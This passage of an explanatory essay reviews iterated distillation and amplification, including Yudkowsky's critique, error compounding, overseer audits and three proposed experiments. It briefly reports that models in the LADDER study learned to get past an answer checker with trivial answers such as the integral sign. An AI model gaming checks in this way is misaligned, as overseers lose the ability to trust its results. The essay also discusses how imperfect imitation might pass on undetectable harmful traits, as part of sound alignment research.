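Some kinds of thinking may not be divisible into smaller tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined workers who each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus, and asked how any number of them could invent an advanced optimisation method that depends on calculus. They might do it by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program, but then their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did, because none of them would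 understand it. Christiano thought people could learn to split such problems properly, and in the discussion below the essay he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later he wrote that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

### What distillation can lose

The second assumption is that a single call to the model can preserve what many calls worked out. Evans and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate two ways this can fail. First, the network may be unable to learn the task. A small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call even when trained on correct answers, and IDA makes learning harder because the model trains on its own answers. Second, IDA can fail with any network, because in general no single call can reproduce the work of an exponentially large tree of calls. They find AlphaZero somewhat encouraging, because its network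 plays very well, though not perfectly, and plays even better when combined with search. They suggest distilling with reinforcement learning, or using the fast model only where it is reliable and decomposing the problem elsewhere. The second suggestion became their third proposed project.

Later work on multiplication supports the first warning and suggests a way around it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models to write out their intermediate steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out the steps. With standard training on questions and answers, it could not go beyond multiplying two four-digit numbers.

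Bai, Pres, Deng and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* A middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits in the two numbers. The successful model stored the products of these pairs and retrieved them when needed, while standard training produced a model that lacked such long-range connections. Adding a training objective that made the model keep track of the running sum fixed this.

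In both studies the model needed some guidance about the intermediate work. As the 2019 document describes it, IDA's distillation step trains the model on the question and the final answer and discards the tree in between. A model that has already learned 84 × 19 may find 384 × 19 easier to learn, but neither study tested that. It seems safer to keep the intermediate answers at first and remove them gradually. That would not address the second warning, since multiplication doesn't need an exponential amount of work.

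Discarding the tree also has a drawback for safety. People might trust an amplified answer because they would endorse each step that led to it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the distilled model may reach the same answer in a completely different way. They count this as an advantage because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient, but it means the answer no longer comes from the steps people would endorse.

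### Do small losses compound?

Yudkowsky's essay also considers how imitation affects a model's goals. He granted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme. But perfect imitation might require a machine that is already dangerously intelligent, so any practical version would be inexact, and he did not know how quickly trustworthiness would decline as the imitation got worse. He thought a copy of Christiano whose only difference was being five IQ points duller would probably be safe, but one that merely passed for human could have any harmful trait that people are unable to detect. Later models would imitate groups of these imperfect copies, and he wanted reason to believe that this second imitation would also preserve goodness.

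Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, raises the worry that subtle losses might be tolerable in one round but not after a hundred. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He replied to Yudkowsky that inaccuracy alone does not make a system misaligned, because misalignment requires optimisation towards something people don't want. He hoped to start with weak models that do no such optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He said these models would "mess up all over the place", but that being less intelligent would not make them work against anyone.

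To keep it that way, Christiano wanted an overseer to inspect how each new model reaches its decisions. Zhu explains that the new model should be stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the team of predecessors that audits it. Christiano also expected that a model which is cautious about its own mistakes and willing to accept correction would want to become more so, and this property could therefore improve from round to round. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about this, and that if so he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

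This is a serious reply, but it defends a more elaborate scheme than the one in the 2019 document. Evans and colleagues describe distillation there as plain supervised learning on answers and mention reinforcement learning only as a possible substitute. Without the audits, nothing in the loop removes an inherited flaw.

Errors can build up quickly when an answer depends on many calls. If a tree splits in two six times, it has 64 calls at the bottom. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. If the 63 steps that combine the answers are equally fallible, the chance that every call and step is right is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect. At each new depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several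 correct answers at once.

Error correction would help a great deal. If three independent calls vote on each of the 64 questions, the majority answer is wrong only if at least two calls err, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 64 majority answers are right rises to about 98%, but this takes three times as many calls. Checking answers can also help. In the shortest-path task, the decomposition tested whether the proposed first point was next to the start and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

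Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes. Pivato gives this as a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that a majority of better-than-chance voters is more reliable than any one of them. Copies of one model make poor voters because a question that misleads one is likely to mislead them all. Zhu therefore lists two problems for Christiano's agenda: making a group of models more reliable than its members, and reducing the number of inputs that would make the whole group go wrong. How to solve these problems while the models grow more capable was still an open question.

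## What three experiments did the 2019 document propose, and what has been learned about them since?

The 2019 document proposed three experiments but reported no results. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote that as of June 2019 they were not working on the experiments and were looking for collaborators. In their forum announcement, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, they warned that anyone who took up a project would still have to choose an objective, a dataset and a model.

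The projects were meant to go further than Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Evans and colleagues wanted to teach a single model many kinds of decomposition and test it on problems outside the range it had trained on. They also considered using amplification after training, so that the finished model could split up hard problems, much as AlphaZero still searches during a match.

### Project 1: school mathematics

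The first project asks whether a model that learns to split up mathematics problems can do better than one trained only on questions and answers. Evans and colleagues give this example:

g(y) = y − 2

f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³

Find the derivative of f at x = 1.

The first sub-problem is to write f as a polynomial. Replacing g(x) with x − 2 gives x(x − 2) + 3x³, which simplifies to 3x³ + x² − 2x. The second is to differentiate this, which gives 9x² + 2x − 2. The third is to set x to 1, which gives 9 + 2 − 2 = 9. Each step needs only part of the original problem, so someone differentiating the polynomial doesn't need to know about g.

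For data, they suggested a set of computer-generated questions from *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). The questions cover arithmetic, algebra, calculus, probability and number theory at roughly the level of a British 16-year-old, with two million training questions of each type. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one character for character. The best model in 2019, a Transformer with 30 million parameters, got 76% right on new questions within the range covered in training and 50% on questions beyond it, such as those with larger numbers or more of them.

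The Transformer's mistakes suggest why decomposition might help. It scored 90% or more on questions that used only addition and subtraction, or only multiplication and division. Accuracy fell to around 50% when questions mixed all four operations with brackets, which required the model to work out intermediate values. It could add up to six ones correctly, but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. Saxton and colleagues concluded that it had learned "relatively shallow tricks" for many question types. It also got 14 out of 40 on questions from real British exams, equivalent to a grade E.

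Evans and colleagues expected the main difficulty to be getting the decompositions. Human experts could write them but would need training, because the way people normally solve a problem probably isn't the most useful way to split it for IDA. It would be easier to begin with an algorithm. The questions were generated by chaining simple ones together, so an algorithm could split them by reversing that process. For example, one question sets *j* = −5 − 28 and asks whether *j*/6 × (−14) is a composite number. It splits into calculating *j* (−33), calculating the product (77), and checking whether 77 is composite. Evans and colleagues were not sure that pieces of this size would suit IDA.

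The 2019 document listed two baselines besides plain supervised learning. One model would learn to produce both the decomposition and the answer. Another would translate the question into input for a symbolic mathematics program. Both approaches have done well since. If the decomposition comes before the answer, the first is close to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out its steps before it answers. This is now a standard way to use language models.

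The second baseline has been tested on the same dataset. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) trained a model to write short programs for a symbolic library, and used the network's own answer if the program failed. The best version scored 88.5% on questions in the familiar range and 77.3% on questions beyond it. The same network without the library scored 79.8% and 52.0%, so nearly all of the improvement on unfamiliar questions came from letting the library do the calculation.

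Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) came closer to IDA's progression from easy problems to hard ones in *LADDER*, which trains language models to solve integrals. A model writes easier variants of each hard integral, then easier variants of those, up to three levels down. It is then trained on the whole collection by reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, went from 1% to 82% on undergraduate integrals. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 73% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, where GPT-4o, a much larger model, got 42%. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 90% when it was also trained on variants of each exam question before answering that question.

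The paper calls this recursive decomposition, but the variants are not parts of the original problem, and their answers are not combined. One example is the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). Its first "simpler" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1), and the next is 1/(x² + 1). Because x⁴ + 2x² + 1 is (x² + 1)², the original integrand already equals 1/(x² + 1), so the second variant is the same problem and the first is harder. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants turned out harder than intended.

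LADDER could tolerate this because, unlike IDA, it had an independent check on every answer. A program compared each proposed solution with a numerical estimate of the integral over five short intervals. The checker had to be fixed after early models learned to get past it with trivial answers, such as the integral sign itself. The result is good evidence that a model can teach itself from a graded series of problems when answers are easy to check, but IDA was designed for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

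Splitting a task into subtasks has worked on long documents. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept the user's text outside the model's input and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. One test required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a dataset. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own and 58 when it could hand pieces to a smaller model. Letting the calls make further calls, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76. But GPT-5 scored 44 with the code environment and no calls to other models, so decomposition accounts for only part of the gain.

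The model in this system generated its own decompositions, without human demonstrations. This removes much of the labour that Evans and colleagues worried about, but also the human guidance that was meant to keep IDA's answers trustworthy. Neither paper derives its method from the 2019 proposal or runs IDA's full loop of amplification and distillation. Simonds and Yoshiyama build on earlier programs that learn from their own checked solutions, and Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning models inspired their work.

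### Project 2: learning from a program's steps

An ordinary computer program already contains a decomposition of its task. A sorting program calls procedures that call other procedures, down to basic operations such as swapping two numbers. A neural network could learn to sort from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. In neural program interpretation, it instead trains on the execution trace, the record of each step the program took. Proponents hope that a network that learns the procedure will handle longer lists than it saw in training.

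Some evidence for this already existed in 2019. Evans and colleagues describe a system by Reed and de Freitas that used one network to run programs for addition, sorting and rotating three-dimensional models. Cai and colleagues then let the system's procedures call themselves, and cleared the network's internal memory at every call. On simple tasks, their version generalised perfectly to larger inputs. Another system could add 500-digit numbers but not 1,000-digit ones.

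The second project would bring this work into IDA in one of two ways. It could train a model to replace a program's long computation with a single call, or with a mixture of single calls and exact steps. Or it could reproduce the earlier results in a more general system that could also learn from people's decompositions in ordinary language. Evans and colleagues suggested starting with arithmetic and sorting, though they doubted that researchers would learn much from these tasks about other uses of IDA.

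They expected the first option to be hard, because distilling a complicated algorithm would introduce errors, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Simpler baselines such as logistic regression might also predict a program's next step better than a neural network. The original program is a difficult baseline too, because it is already exact, and a network that imitates it step by step will mostly just be slower.

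Researchers later used traces in a simpler way with language models. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps, including the steps of running a program, into a "scratchpad" of text. The scratchpad keeps everything in one growing sequence, whereas amplification gives each sub-problem to a separate call whose input contains nothing else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements directly in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*.

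Their models evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two small Transformers of the same design trained on the same executions. One read the whole trace so far, while the other read only the call it was working on and passed only the answer back to the call above. The table shows how often each got the final answer right as the traces grew longer. A length of 1 equals 595 tokens, the longest trace allowed in training.

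| Length of trace | Separate calls | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

10% is about what guessing among ten possible digits would achieve. The model with separate calls got worse only at the greatest lengths, where some individual calls were also longer than any in training.

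Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. Suppose an inner call returns a value that stays visible in the trace and happens to equal the final answer in the training examples. A model that reads the whole trace can learn to copy this value, and will fail when the two values differ. Yang and colleagues also prove a more general result. Let Π(*x*) be the part of a trace *x* that belongs to the current call, and suppose the correct next step depends only on Π(*x*). If a learner finds a rule for whole traces that fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits it using Π(*x*) alone, then the learner's rule will get some sub-problem right inside a training trace but wrong when that sub-problem appears by itself. This is because a rule that gave the same answers with the surroundings removed would itself fit the data using Π(*x*) alone, so it couldn't be shorter than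 every rule that does.

This result is the best support I know of for the hope, common to the first two projects, that decomposition would help on problems larger than those in training. It also gives a reason to hide the rest of a problem from whoever works on one part, as Ought did in its experiments with people. But the experiment didn't test the harder half of the second project, because the programs supplied perfect decompositions and the models never had to compress a finished computation into one call.

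### Project 3: deciding when to think longer

After training, an IDA system can answer a question with a single fast call or with amplification, which is slower but should be more reliable. The third project studies how the system should choose between them. Doing this well is called adaptive computation, since the amount of computing depends on the question.

In the simplest version, the system always makes the fast call, then decides whether to also run a slow process of at most *n* calls. Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The system could learn the decision directly, from training in which both processes run on every question, or it could use a calibrated model and run the slow process when the model's confidence is low.

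An invented example shows how the second method would work. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and running the slow process carries a penalty of 0.1. If the slow process is right 95% of the time, its average score is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The fast answer is already available and carries no further penalty, so its average score is its probability of being right, *p*. The system should therefore run the slow process whenever *p* is below 0.85. Running it would raise the average score by 0.15 when *p* is 0.7 and lower it by 0.05 when *p* is 0.9.

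The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If the model reports 90% on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, the system will keep its fast answers and lose 0.25 on each one. The example also assumes that the slow process does equally well on every question, but questions that are hard for the fast model are probably harder for the slow process too. If the fast answer is right 55% of the time on some questions and the slow one 60%, the 5-point gain is smaller than the 10-point penalty for using the slow process. So a system has to predict how much further thinking will help, which is harder than recognizing that a question is difficult, and even that proved hard in the 2018 study.

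Evans and colleagues also wanted to use adaptive computation during training, by skipping amplification on problems that the fast model already solves. They suggested drawing data from the mathematics and programming tasks, where it is easy to vary how much work a problem needs, and from tasks such as planning and chess, where a rough answer improves with effort. The baselines would use a fixed amount of computation on every question or follow a simple rule for using more on hard ones.

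It was reasonable to expect these baselines to be strong. Saxton and colleagues had found that a network that learned when to stop computing did worse than one given a fixed number of extra steps before it answered. Raising that number from 0 to 16 improved performance. Other results available in 2019 were mixed, and AlphaZero used a fixed share of its remaining time on each move.

Variable thinking time has since become ordinary in reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering that can be short for one question and very long for another. Users can often choose a general level of effort, and Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its medium setting. The effort setting partly serves the same purpose as the cost in the example, but the user doesn't state what a correct answer is worth. Within that setting, the model's training largely determines when it stops. This is closer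 to Evans and colleagues' first method than to their second, because no step requires comparing a calibrated confidence with a cost.

A model that can vary how much computation it uses may still use it badly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, allowing a second level of calls raised the average cost per question from $0.43 to $1.10, but accuracy only rose from 56.0% to 56.5%, which is no real difference on 50 questions. The standard deviation of the cost was $3.25, so a few questions must have cost far more than the average. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports redundant calls, long delays and a "token explosion" of unnecessary text. LADDER runs a separate round of training before every exam question, whether or not the question needs it. Deciding when more computation is worthwhile, the subject of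 the third project, is still a practical problem, although these systems came from a different line of research.

### Who took up the projects

The Alignment Newsletter of October 2019 called the document an excellent way to begin a first project on IDA or AI safety, and praised its explanation of the method. On the forum, one reader asked for a follow-up post if anyone took on the projects or decided against them, and another agreed. A third asked whether IDA was supposed to imitate the basic operations of human thought or to predict directly what a person would produce after ten minutes of work. The 2018 study had attempted something close to the latter.

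The clearest record of someone considering the projects comes from Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan. In 2019 he listed 23 possible research projects from his reading on IDA, and one entry was any of the three in the document. Adaptive computation looked the most interesting to him, but also seemed to need the most study. He chose a different idea, from Christiano's writing on reliability, about what happens to IDA when the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. This was not one of the three experiments, but it overlaps with a question Evans and colleagues listed under the first project, about how well an amplified model copes with noise and error.

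Möhn adapted Christiano and colleagues' code, helped by Saunders, who shared his own version. In a first round with easy tasks, a tiny model learned to be more reliable than the amplified system training it. This is mildly encouraging, given the worry that errors will accumulate from round to round. Möhn warned that such a small experiment gave few insights, and that his own mistakes had made some other results useless. He had planned to move on to reinforcement learning, but stopped in March 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Christiano had paid for nine months of his work and that two other funders then turned him down. He also thought he should have studied machine learning properly before trying to produce results.

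Ought moved on to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help people find and analyse scientific papers. Evans began studying whether language models tell the truth. In 2021 he, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and that a model may get wrong by imitating those people.
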